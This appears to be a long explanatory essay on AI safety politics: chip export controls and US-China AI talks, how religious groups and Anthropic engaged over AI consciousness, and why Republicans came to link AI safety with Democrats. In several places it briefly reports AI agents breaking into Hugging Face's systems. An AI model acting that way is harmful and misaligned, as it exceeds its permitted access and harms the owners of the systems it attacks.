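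Hawks support export controls on AI chips because they expect the country with more computing power to build better AI. People who want a slowdown support the controls partly because American companies could spend more time on safety without losing their lead if Chinese companies were further behind. They also want governments to be able to verify a treaty limiting training runs, which would be hard without knowing how many chips each country had. Governments can count AI chips because they are physical objects made in a few factories, and rules requiring sellers to keep track of their customers would make counting easier.

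In a June 2026 essay, Amodei gave a more modest reason. He wrote that many safety advocates had focused on policies that "preserve optionality", including chip controls and transparency laws, because they couldn't get stronger ones. He did not think these policies were enough.

Supporters of a slowdown and China hawks would come into conflict once the chip controls had worked. If a country has a twelve-month lead and uses nine months of it for safety, only three months remain. Supporters of a slowdown would call this a good use of the lead, but a hawk might see it as a dangerous loss. China might also demand access to chips as a condition of signing a treaty, and people who value the controls mainly as a bargaining tool would be more willing to agree.

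### Does race talk create the race?

Critics of the hawks say that talk of a race makes one more likely. If American writers announce that the first country to build superintelligence can disarm all the others, Chinese leaders have a reason to try to build it first. American officials then point to the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. Aschenbrenner's essay is open to this criticism because it says that Beijing had not yet "woken up" to AGI and publicly gives Beijing reasons to do so.

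He replies that China would notice anyway, because no major government could ignore AI as companies reached valuations in the trillions and their models started to automate programming. Events since then partly support him. When Anthropic announced its hacking model Mythos Preview in April 2026, one Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared his country to a fighter still sharpening swords against an enemy with a Gatling gun. The model's abilities were enough to alarm him, without an essay about the free world.

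Still, a government that knows AI is powerful has to decide whether its rival would negotiate. Talk of permanent American dominance could persuade China that restraint would be pointless. The critics are probably right that such talk makes a deal harder, even if China would have invested heavily in AI anyway.

### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance?

A second objection is that the controls push China to build its own chips, after which the United States would have no influence over its supply. Anthropic answers that China was already trying to do so. Beijing started its Made in China 2025 program and a national chip investment fund years before the controls. Anthropic cites a forecast, based on company plans, that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced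 machines for printing chips and can't make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Recent evidence partly supports both sides. The US government now lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a less advanced chip, with a license. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to develop its own, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If China is declining chips it could buy, it does seem determined to become self-reliant. But Bessent also thought China was "probably many years behind", which fits Anthropic's figures, though he and Anthropic both have an interest in saying so.

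The hawks haven't always agreed about how much a shortage of chips holds China back. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the chips China could already make were good enough. He estimated that Huawei's were only two to three times worse than Nvidia's for the same money, and he expected electricity to limit the largest projects more than chips. According to Anthropic, executives at leading Chinese AI companies have since named a shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blamed the export controls. So far Anthropic's view looks closer to the truth, at least for the years that matter most to people who expect superintelligence soon.

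The controls have not kept Chinese models far behind. Anthropic estimates that American models lead by "at least several months", and it attributes the small gap to smuggling and other loopholes, Chinese talent, and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to American performance at lower cost in January 2025, Amodei argued that this made export controls even more important. He may be right, since a talented rival would do even better with more chips. But it is hard to say what evidence would count against the controls if Chinese failures and successes are both treated as arguments for them.

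### How Chinese officials and scholars talk about AI safety

Chinese officials' public statements on AI in 2026 are about relations between governments and seldom mention the people who campaign for AI safety, though they share some of the field's language. When Xi Jinping met President Trump in November, he called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and make sure it "always remains under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

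They usually combine this concern with a demand for equal treatment. Foreign minister Wang Yi wants the two countries to discuss rules that would apply worldwide (Global Times, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Mao Ning, a ministry spokesperson, called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form exclusive groups (UA.News, *China urges against dividing countries into blocs in AI development*). Another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

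These statements sound more cosmopolitan than Aschenbrenner's proposal for an alliance of democracies, but they also serve the interests of a country that wants access to American chips. Anthropic similarly suggests that Chinese officials who call the export controls futile are trying to influence American policy.

The views of Chinese scholars and engineers are harder to summarize. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua, thought the American and Chinese governments could compare ways of managing AI's effects on society, such as youth unemployment, and would get on better if they discussed chips separately. Anthropic says a growing number of people in China's AI laboratories and policy community worry about safety, but Chinese companies' safety practices still lag behind those of American companies.

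### The US-China talks

The two governments have started to talk about AI risk while competing harder over chips. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Xi and Trump agreed to start a dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Bessent said one aim was to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors".

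The US and Chinese governments went further when Xi visited Washington in September. They agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, to hold the next round of talks by November. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing said it respected the American wording, but it continued to use "artificial intelligence" itself.

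The governments still had to decide when to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations would allow. He said China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

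Events seem to have done more to bring about these talks than arguments from the AI safety field. The May summit came a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which drew attention to AI hacking, and the incident channel came two months after the Hugging Face attack. The administration that agreed to the talks also rejects much of the domestic AI policy the field wants.

The November chip rule was an early test of the new arrangement. It took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. China's Commerce Ministry had already threatened countermeasures, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but the meeting went ahead, and the Chinese account of it included a promise of more cooperation on AI.

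The next day Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and that AI should not take major military action by itself. He said competition would not affect this agreement, but gave no details of how either country could check that the other was keeping it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

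## How secular are these communities, and how has AI safety dealt with religious groups?

About four in five effective altruists and nine in ten rationalists are atheist, agnostic or otherwise not religious, compared with fewer than three in ten Americans. Even so, AI safety and religious groups came into much closer contact in 2025 and 2026. An AI company and the Vatican each began some of that contact, and several Protestant writers took up the subject because of the news.

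### What the surveys found

In the *EA Survey 2022*, 79.8 percent of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, about the same as in 2019. There is no newer figure because the survey team saves space by asking about religion only in some years, and it left the question out in 2024. When an earlier survey also omitted it, a reader complained that EA tries to recruit groups that are scarce in the survey data and neglects groups the survey doesn't count. The team agreed that this was a drawback, since in those years it can't check whether religious members are less satisfied with EA than others.

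The 2023 LessWrong census asked people about their own religious views and about their family's views when they were growing up.

| | Family | Respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Committed theist | 24.5% | 3.7% |
| Lukewarm theist | 35.8% | 2.4% |
| Deist, pantheist or similar | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| Agnostic | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| Atheist but spiritual | 5.2% | 10.4% |
| Atheist and not spiritual | 17.4% | 67.1% |
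| Mixed or other | 6.5% | – |

About 60 percent of respondents (325 people) grew up in theist families, but only about 6 percent (33 people) were theists themselves. Even if all 33 theists came from theist families, about nine in ten people from such families did not share their family's belief. In the previous year's census, *2022 Survey Results*, a similar 55 percent of respondents came from theist families.

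The census doesn't show whether many respondents were already atheists when they found LessWrong or were persuaded by Yudkowsky's essays there, which often use religion as an example of bad reasoning. The median respondent gave a 1 percent chance that God exists and a 10 percent chance that we live in a computer simulation.

The American public is far more religious. *Who Are Religiously Unaffiliated Americans?*, by PRRI, an institute that surveys American religion, reports that 28 percent of adults were unaffiliated in 2025. A fifth of them are atheists, according to PRRI figures quoted in adamfoxie's blog post *The Largest Spiritual Non Religious Group Seems To be Very Quiet, Why?* (2026). Fewer than 6 percent of all adults are therefore atheists, compared with more than 77 percent of the LessWrong respondents.

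A fairer comparison would show a smaller gap, but the differences between the surveys could not plausibly explain all 70 points. Half of the LessWrong respondents lived outside the United States, many of them in less religious countries such as Germany and Britain. They were also young, with a median age of 29, and unaffiliated Americans tend to be younger than Christians. PRRI asks people what religion they belong to, while LessWrong asks what they believe, and an American who belongs to no church may still believe in God.

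Secular Americans also lean left. Forty-five percent of the religiously unaffiliated identify as liberal, compared with 16 percent of white Christians. The lack of religion in EA may therefore explain some of its politics, but about 77 percent of effective altruists were left of center in 2022, a much larger share than among unaffiliated Americans. Atheists may well be more liberal than the rest of the unaffiliated, in which case the gap between them and effective altruists would be smaller.

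The 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey, which asked readers about their current religion and religious background, is probably the best place to look for newer data.

### Religious members

If about 80 percent of effective altruists have no religion, about 20 percent presumably have one. Only 2.9 percent leaned right in the same survey, so even if all of them were religious, about six in seven religious respondents did not lean right. A religious effective altruist would probably be well to the left of a conservative pastor's congregation.

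Some of these members have formed their own groups, such as EA for Christians. One commenter on the 2022 results doubted that such efforts could reach conservatives. The commenter thought it would be extremely good if Christian conservatives gave their money more effectively, but that this would never happen under EA's name. In the commenter's view, they would need separate institutions built for people who put community first, and probably by such people too. This prediction is hard to test while so few conservatives have heard of EA.

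Another commenter wondered whether religious members, like conservatives, keep their views to themselves at EA events, which would make the movement look more secular than it is.

Religious rationalists are rarer. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 24 people said they practiced a form of Christianity, 16 Judaism and 14 Buddhism. Together with a few Muslims and Hindus, these respondents outnumber the theists, so some seem to practice a religion without believing in a god.

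### What the Vatican wants

Pope Leo XIV made AI a theme of his papacy from the start. Within days of his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical (a formal letter of papal teaching) *Rerum Novarum* addressed the Industrial Revolution. He saw AI as part of another such revolution. The Boston Pilot's *Old and new* summarizes *Antiqua et Nova*, a document that two Vatican departments had issued that January under Pope Francis. The document describes AI as a tool that can perform sophisticated tasks but can't think.

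Leo signed his own encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on May 15, 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). His main demand is to "disarm" AI, by which he means freeing it from military and economic competition and keeping it from dominating humanity, without giving up the technology. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo takes aim at big tech in sweeping encyclical on AI* (2026) reports that he also wants stricter national and international regulation of AI companies. He warns that AI tends to give more power to people who already have money, expertise and data.

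The encyclical is about 42,300 words long in English, according to Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*, and covers many other subjects. Leo wants people to make every decision about the use of weapons. He says companies should not use AI or the profits from it to justify systematic job losses, and he asks for retraining and legal protection for workers at risk. He doesn't regard the technology itself as humanity's enemy.

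Many people in AI safety would agree with much of this, especially on concentrated power, but the Church had its own reasons for saying it. In 1891, *Rerum Novarum* already addressed how new technology divided owners from workers.

Vatican officials wanted an AI company to speak alongside the pope at the launch on May 25 and chose Anthropic, according to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?*, which draws on New York Times reporting. Chris Olah, the co-founder who represented Anthropic, told the audience that commercial and geopolitical pressure can conflict with doing the right thing. He asked religious communities, scholars and governments to look closely at AI and push events in a better direction. The pope has since set up a Vatican commission on AI.

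### Anthropic's private meetings

Olah had started talking to religious thinkers months earlier. He leads the team that studies how Anthropic's Claude models work internally, and he grew up among evangelicals in Toronto before leaving Christianity. In late summer 2025, he wanted to talk to a Catholic who would take seriously the question of whether AI might be conscious. He chose Charles Camosy, a moral theologian who writes about the treatment of animals, and got an introduction from Peter Singer, whose pond argument helped inspire effective altruism.

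That fall, Olah began contacting thinkers from other faiths. Anthropic brought dozens of religious scholars to private meetings and had many of them sign agreements not to reveal its unpublished research. Elizabeth Dias, a New York Times reporter, interviewed Olah and 20 participants, among them Catholics, Jews, Sikhs and evangelicals, for a story republished in The Indian Express as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*. She reports that Anthropic wanted to raise the possibility of AI consciousness and to learn how to apply religious traditions of moral thought to Claude's training. Olah reasoned that the world would be safer if models chose to be good.

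At a dinner in San Francisco in April 2026, Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and former computer engineer, noticed that his hosts spoke about Claude as if it were conscious. Olah told Dias that he doesn't know whether any AI model is conscious, but he thinks that if models might suffer, people should avoid harming them. Many of the scholars arrived skeptical and left ready to take the question seriously. A few became convinced, while others remained uneasy.

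These changes of mind are weak evidence about consciousness. Anthropic chose the guests and presented the case, and the confidentiality agreements may keep outside experts from checking what persuaded the guests. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, also objected to how lavishly the company had entertained people who had signed such agreements.

The encyclical then ruled out the possibility Olah had been raising, stating that AI systems have no experiences, body or conscience, and feel neither joy nor pain. According to the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo's account of Dias's *NYT* story, Olah saw an advance copy a few days before the launch and proposed withdrawing from the event. He went ahead, but he and his team privately urged the pope's advisers to take machine consciousness seriously, and the text didn't change. Anthropic declined to discuss the conversations.

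Letters from Leo says Olah acted in good faith but didn't understand the Church, whose members receive an encyclical as authoritative teaching. It also describes its writer's meeting with an AI company's main contact for Catholics, who didn't know what an encyclical was. A field with more religious people in it might have avoided that mistake. It might also have recognized that the Church was least likely to change its position on consciousness, while the pope was already asking for more on regulation and the power of AI companies than most governments were prepared to give.

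### Protestants respond to the news

Protestant writers seem to have taken up AI risk without being approached by AI companies. In September 2026, soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned and warned that AI might kill everyone, three Christian publications ran articles on the danger within a week. *AI takeover*, in the British newspaper Evangelicals Now, cited the researcher's warning and the attack on Hugging Face. Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, asked why nobody cared that the heads of leading AI companies considered their systems almost beyond human control. Munroe (2026), in *Hey, Evangelicals, You Did This!*, wrote that Christians should be "screaming from the rooftops."

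The warning changed as it spread. Evangelicals Now attributed to one researcher the estimate that there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade. Munroe attributed a 10 percent estimate to the leaders of AI companies and said it could happen by the end of this decade, four years away, if nobody adds guardrails.

Churches have also begun to take formal positions. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held a summit on AI in August, and the National Association of Evangelicals issued a policy statement in the fall. Its president, Walter Kim, said that AI raises the question of what it means to be human. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, expects churches to matter politically because they are good at helping people voice worries about institutions they depend on. Some religious conservatives had already signed a 2025 statement against building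 superintelligence and had opposed preemption.

Religious people who are anxious about AI don't always support slowing it down. Mint's *AI has a god problem* describes a sermon in which Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God." In roughly 50 years of preaching, he has not seen his members so anxious about anything else, including wars and the economy. But he agrees with President Trump that the United States shouldn't slow down and let China get ahead. He expects AI to play a part in the end times described in the Book of Revelation, and he believes he is ready for them. People who think catastrophe is part of God's plan may feel less need to prevent it.

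Some investors are also courting Christians, but with the opposite message from AI safety advocates. Peter Thiel and Katherine Boyle, a close ally of Vice President JD Vance, present technological progress as a religious duty, according to Newsbeast's *Δισεκατομμυριούχοι της Silicon Valley επιστρατεύουν τον Χριστιανισμό*, a Greek account of reporting by Mother Jones. They say AI will strengthen the traditional family by letting mothers work from home and giving every child a digital tutor. Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, also associates people who want to regulate or slow AI with the Antichrist. Newsbeast reports that conservative voters have gradually grown less suspicious of AI, but this may have more to do with Trump's support for the industry than with theology.

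According to PRRI (2026), 13 percent of Americans are white evangelical Protestants and another 12 percent are white Catholics. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to seek religious allies. The investors can speak to conservative Christians as political friends, which few people in AI safety can do.

### Where religious and secular arguments agree

The encyclical says that people have dignity because they exist, whatever their abilities, wealth or past choices. In his pond argument, Singer likewise gives a stranger's life the same weight as a neighbor's. Christians and effective altruists can therefore agree that people would still matter if machines did all the useful work. This matters in practice to anyone who expects AI to make human labor unnecessary, because the economy might then provide people with very little unless someone insisted on more.

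Protecting children is easier common ground. Leo wants regulation to protect young people from violent or degrading AI content, grooming and sexual exploitation. Few secular people would disagree, and legislators can write such rules without deciding whether AI might cause extinction. But the AI safety field has worked mainly on catastrophic risks. An effective altruist who compares causes by the number of lives at stake might support child protection without funding it.

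Religious and secular people can also agree that nobody should build a conscious machine. Some Christians find it blasphemous for engineers to create a new kind of consciousness. A secular researcher might oppose it because such a machine could suffer, perhaps in millions of copies. The pope thinks these systems can't have experiences at all, so he has neither reason to object. He worries instead that people will mistake a machine for a person or stop looking for the company of other people. All of them could still support a ban on conscious AI, although the pope might think it bans something impossible.

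They can also agree on the pace of AI, since people who think an AI arms race is wrong and people who think it will kill everyone both want governments to stop it.

### Where they clash

The dispute over machine consciousness comes from a disagreement about why anyone matters morally. Singer has long argued that a creature's interests count because it can suffer or enjoy its life, whatever its species. If he is right, a machine with the same capacities would matter too, and researchers could learn something about its moral status by studying its internal workings. Olah is trying to do this, and Anthropic has said that its models show signs of introspection.

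Such evidence probably wouldn't matter to the Church. The encyclical says AI systems lack bodies, don't mature through relationships and don't know love or responsibility from within. A finding that Claude can report on its own internal states wouldn't show that it has a body or has matured through relationships. Catholics also have a reason to distrust any test based on abilities, since a newborn baby or a person with severe dementia might do worse on it than a machine.

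People outside religious groups also object to treating AI as a person. Anthropic lets Claude end conversations with users who abuse it. An AI executive at Microsoft has warned that training models as if they were conscious is dangerous. Other critics say companies can avoid blame for the harm their products do by treating their models as independent beings. Sam Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, said that giving AI models religious force or surrendering human judgment to them was "a real safety issue."

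These communities and religious groups also tend to reason differently about morality. In the 2023 LessWrong census, 64 percent of respondents leaned toward consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. Utilitarianism is its best-known form. Only 5.5 percent leaned toward deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and 16 percent leaned toward virtue ethics. Catholic teaching, by contrast, combines an emphasis on virtue with firm prohibitions.

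The difference affects how each side would judge a policy. Suppose automating an industry put a million people out of work but made medicine cheap enough to save two million lives. A consequentialist would probably approve and then look for ways to compensate the workers. The pope warns against a future that "reduces the other to a means," so he would first ask whether the workers had any say. He could still support cheap medicine, but two million lives saved would not settle the matter for him. He would also probably reject the longtermist argument that a tiny cut in extinction risk can outweigh a great deal of help for poor people alive today.

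Transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome the limits of the human body, may be the hardest disagreement to set aside. In the LessWrong census, 24 people had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork, so that a company would freeze them after death in the hope that future doctors could revive them. Another 113 wanted to sign up but hadn't gotten around to it. Only 20 respondents were committed theists. Christians also hope to live again after death, but they expect God to bring it about. The pope compares AI to the Tower of Babel, which people in the Book of Genesis built to reach heaven and secure their own power.

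People who agree about slowing AI can disagree about what the extra time is for. Many rationalists want a delay so that researchers can learn to build a safe superintelligence, which might then cure aging. That goal might horrify a Christian ally. The alliance could work well while the question is whether to slow down, but break up once someone claims to have made superintelligence safe.

### Is AI safety itself a religion?

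Critics of AI safety have often compared it to a religion. Its members expect an immensely powerful being to arrive soon and bring either paradise or the end of the world. They have founding texts, mainly Yudkowsky's, and many effective altruists pledge a tenth of their income, like a tithe. Eighteen percent of respondents to the 2023 LessWrong survey had attended a Secular Solstice, a winter gathering that rationalists created as an alternative to religious holidays. Since most of them grew up in theist families and stopped believing, a critic could say that AI has replaced their religion.

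Dias similarly thought that Anthropic's Olah had the expertise and zeal of a good evangelist, and that the company was telling a new kind of creation story.

The usual reply is that these resemblances don't show whether the fears are justified. Epidemiologists also warn of mass death and ask people to change how they live, some of them zealously. Unlike a belief about the afterlife, a claim about AI can be checked against evidence. Researchers can test whether a model deceives its users or helps someone make a weapon, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Hinton and Bengio came to the same worry through decades of work in computer science.

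The people who hold these beliefs also disagree about matters that a creed would probably settle. In the census, the middle half of the answers for the year of the singularity ranged from 2033 to 2060. Some respondents expected it much later, and about 30 percent of survey takers gave no year.

The reply is weaker for predictions about machines that nobody has built yet. If someone says that the first superintelligence will kill everyone, no experiment can safely confirm it, and years without a disaster don't disprove it. Believers may rely on the judgment of a few respected thinkers, as members of a church do. But the prediction that today's systems are safe enough to keep scaling up has the same weakness, because the first clear evidence against it could also come too late.

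The claim that AI fills the gap left by religion is easier to check. If it is true, people who lost their faith should worry about AI more than people who never had one. The 2025 Astral Codex Ten survey asked about religious background, current religion and existential risk from AI, so an analyst could compare the two groups after adjusting for age and education. A large difference would suggest that losing faith makes people more inclined to believe in an AI catastrophe, but it wouldn't be evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

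## Why did many Republicans come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause?

In 2023 AI safety still had prominent Republican supporters. Senator Josh Hawley had co-written a framework for licensing advanced AI, and two of the four senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation were Republicans. By the end of 2025 President Trump had repealed the main federal safety rules, his vice president had mocked the subject at an international summit, and his AI adviser was publicly attacking effective altruists. The most important cause was probably President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which tied safety rules to a Democratic president a year before an election. Technology investors then did much to reinforce that association, and hardly anyone in the Republican Party had a reason to object.

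### Bankman-Fried and the Flynn campaign

Effective altruists made their first serious attempt to elect one of their own in a Democratic primary. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown, ran for Congress in a new Oregon district and campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. A super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $10 million supporting him, a huge sum for a first-time candidate in a House primary. Flynn finished a distant second.

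Bankman-Fried personally gave more than $40 million to political causes that year, according to Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*. The public knew him as a Democratic donor, but Ryan Salame, another executive at his exchange, gave nearly $23 million, almost all of it to Republicans. Prosecutors later alleged that Bankman-Fried had used customers' money and his colleagues' names to get around donation limits.

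After FTX collapsed, Sam Bankman-Fried claimed to have given about equally to both parties. In an interview quoted by Quartz, he said "all my Republican donations were dark", meaning that they went through groups that don't name their donors. He had expected bad press if people found out. Hiding these donations made the best-known effective altruist in the country look like an ordinary Democratic megadonor.

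Sam Bankman-Fried probably had little effect on what Republicans thought of AI safety. His fraud damaged effective altruism's reputation in both parties, and most of his political donations had no obvious connection to AI. When Republicans began to complain about the movement's influence on AI policy, they named a different donor.

### Fellows and think tanks in Washington

That donor was Dustin Moskovitz. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government.

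Open Philanthropy had also given more than $15 million that year to RAND, a large think tank, for work on AI and biosecurity. Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, had drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI and told colleagues elsewhere that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Horizon replied that it doesn't screen applicants for their beliefs about AI or direct them to particular offices. A 2022 Open Philanthropy document had said the program would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, though it also promised ideological diversity.

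The critics Bordelon quoted were mostly academics and ethics watchdogs, and they weren't complaining about Democrats. The academics wanted Congress to deal with bias, privacy and misinformation, and one had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They feared that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers and that licensing would protect companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic from competition.

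Conservatives presented this as a story about the left. A Daily Caller News Foundation summary began by calling Open Philanthropy "left-wing". Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited Bordelon's article in a July 2024 letter (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He was investigating whether outside groups had used the 1970 law to place staff who then helped carry out Biden's AI policy. Agencies don't have to report such placements to the government's personnel office, so Congress couldn't easily count them. The committee's announcement, *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, describes Moskovitz as a leader of effective altruism and presents his fellows as a way for large technology companies to write their own rules.

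Republicans had some reason to investigate ties between AI safety funders and the Biden White House. Jason Matheny, the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), held senior White House jobs under Biden in 2021 and 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET, who helped design the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. CSET got nearly all its money from Open Philanthropy, whose main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, which supported the restrictions. Buchanan answered that he followed every ethics rule, reported only to Biden and senior White House staff, and held a kind of appointment that Trump had also used. The government reimbursed Georgetown for Buchanan's salary, so taxpayers ultimately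 paid it rather than Moskovitz.

Moskovitz was also easy for Republicans to distrust because he had pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. A Republican could reasonably conclude from this history that the people around AI safety sided with the Democrats, even if none of them took instructions from anyone.

### Biden's executive order

Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, and it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defense. It also gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, many of them unrelated to catastrophic risks. Some concerned discrimination in health programs, the use of AI to decide who gets government benefits, and visas for skilled immigrants.

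People disagree about how much of the order came from the AI safety field. Politico later reported, according to VentureBeat, that RAND researchers had strongly influenced the order's reporting requirements. Shortly before the order came out, Matheny, who by then ran RAND, told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action". A RAND spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. Both statements could be true, since officials can use a think tank's analysis without its chief executive drafting anything.

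The order's safety measures were popular. In an Ipsos poll that fall, more than 70 percent of both Democrats and Republicans supported many of its initiatives, such as developing tests to make sure AI systems are safe, according to Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden's AI-safety order* (2024). Only 39 percent of Republicans supported its immigration measures. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst, told Defense One that the order was mostly about gathering information and that many people would agree with its details.

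The Republican Party's platform of July 2024 promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, calling it "dangerous" and saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, blamed Biden for the backlash. He argued that by acting alone, with an order of about 110 pages, Biden had "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing support for legislation in both parties.

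Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a replacement, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It also required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

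The Trump administration kept more of Biden's AI safety work than its rhetoric suggests. It renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation instead of closing it. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, thinks the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also makes progress on some topics that matter for safety. Republican officials seem to have objected more to Biden's program and the word "safety" than to safety measures in general.

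### The Republican case

Republican objections to AI safety rules begin with a concern about free speech. Before ChatGPT, social media companies had removed posts about covid and elections, often through departments called "trust and safety" and sometimes after government officials had complained. Many conservatives concluded that "safety" was a polite word for censorship. They thought AI made the problem worse, because when a company trains a model to avoid an opinion, there is no deleted post to find. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it depicted Nazi German soldiers as racially diverse. Many conservatives took this as proof that developers were already building their own politics into AI.

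Cruz made the legal version of this argument in a November 2024 letter to the attorney general, quoted at length in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). He wrote that European governments had used technology laws against Elon Musk's X for not censoring alleged misinformation. He argued that if Americans copied European rules on AI, their government would gain the same power over speech.

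He also objected to how the rules were being made. The Biden administration had signed an AI treaty without sending it to the Senate and was working with foreign bodies that American voters couldn't remove. He asked the Justice Department to investigate whether one of them, the British Centre for the Governance of AI, should have registered as a foreign agent. The center had lobbied in Washington and was co-hosting a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI Safety Institute. He thought China was building its AI industry without such burdens.

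The charge of censorship is weak, because the text of Biden's order contained little about online speech beyond watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen doesn't restrict anyone's political opinions. But Biden had put such tests in the same document as civil rights measures, and Cruz treated the two as one program. He wrote that the British center "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks. The conference he complained about, however, concerned severe risks from the most advanced models.

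Cruz later investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, which he called a "woke AI nonprofit", over its part in an AI bill in Texas. The forum is a privacy group whose concerns are closer to those of the AI ethics scholars who had been quarreling with the AI safety field for years. A senator who wanted fewer rules could easily see the ethics and safety camps as one lobby for more regulation.

The more general worry about government power over models is reasonable. An agency that can refuse to license a model can also pressure its developer over what the model says. Republicans have also created this problem in office. In July 2025 Trump told federal agencies not to buy "woke" AI, which gives officials another way to influence a model's answers.

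### The tech right and effective accelerationism

While politicians argued about Biden's order, people in Silicon Valley were having a separate argument that at first had little to do with either party. In May 2022, a pseudonymous Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a play on effective altruism. Supporters of e/acc think people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible.

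Marc Andreessen funded the idea and made it more respectable. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* appeared in October 2023, the same month as Bordelon's article and Biden's order. It blamed regulation and pessimism for holding back progress, and it listed "existential risk" beside "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as names for the same campaign to demoralize society. This gave readers who already associated "trust and safety" with censorship a reason to see AI safety the same way.

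The following month OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. Some of the directors had ties to effective altruism, and accelerationists blamed "doomers" for the decision. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen reposted a thread in which a company founder told the doomers they had taken their shot. Beff Jezos said the doomers' plan had always been to infiltrate and subvert. Many people in Silicon Valley who had never cared about AI safety now saw it as a threat to the companies they worked for or invested in.

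In July 2024 Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, endorsed Trump. They argued that Biden's regulators were crushing startups, or "Little Tech". Fortune's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (2024) quotes Horowitz as saying the future of their business was "literally at stake". Besides AI policy, they were angry about cryptocurrency rules and a proposed tax on unrealized investment gains. California's SB 1047 was moving through the legislature that summer, so they could also point to AI regulation from Democrats at the state level.

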